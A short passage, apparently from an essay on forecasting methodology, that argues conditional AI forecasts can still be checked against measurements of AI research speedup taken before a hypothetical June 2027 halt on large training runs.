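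A conditional forecast has the opposite weakness, because its author can always say the condition wasn't met. With the bridge, an inspector can examine the old beams and see how deep the cracks were. With AI, we can look at the measurements up to the time somebody intervened. Suppose governments stop the largest training runs in June 2027. If AI was by then speeding up research by a factor of three or four, the forecast was on track. If the factor had stayed at 1.7 since November, the forecast was probably already off track, and the governments' decision shouldn't excuse it.
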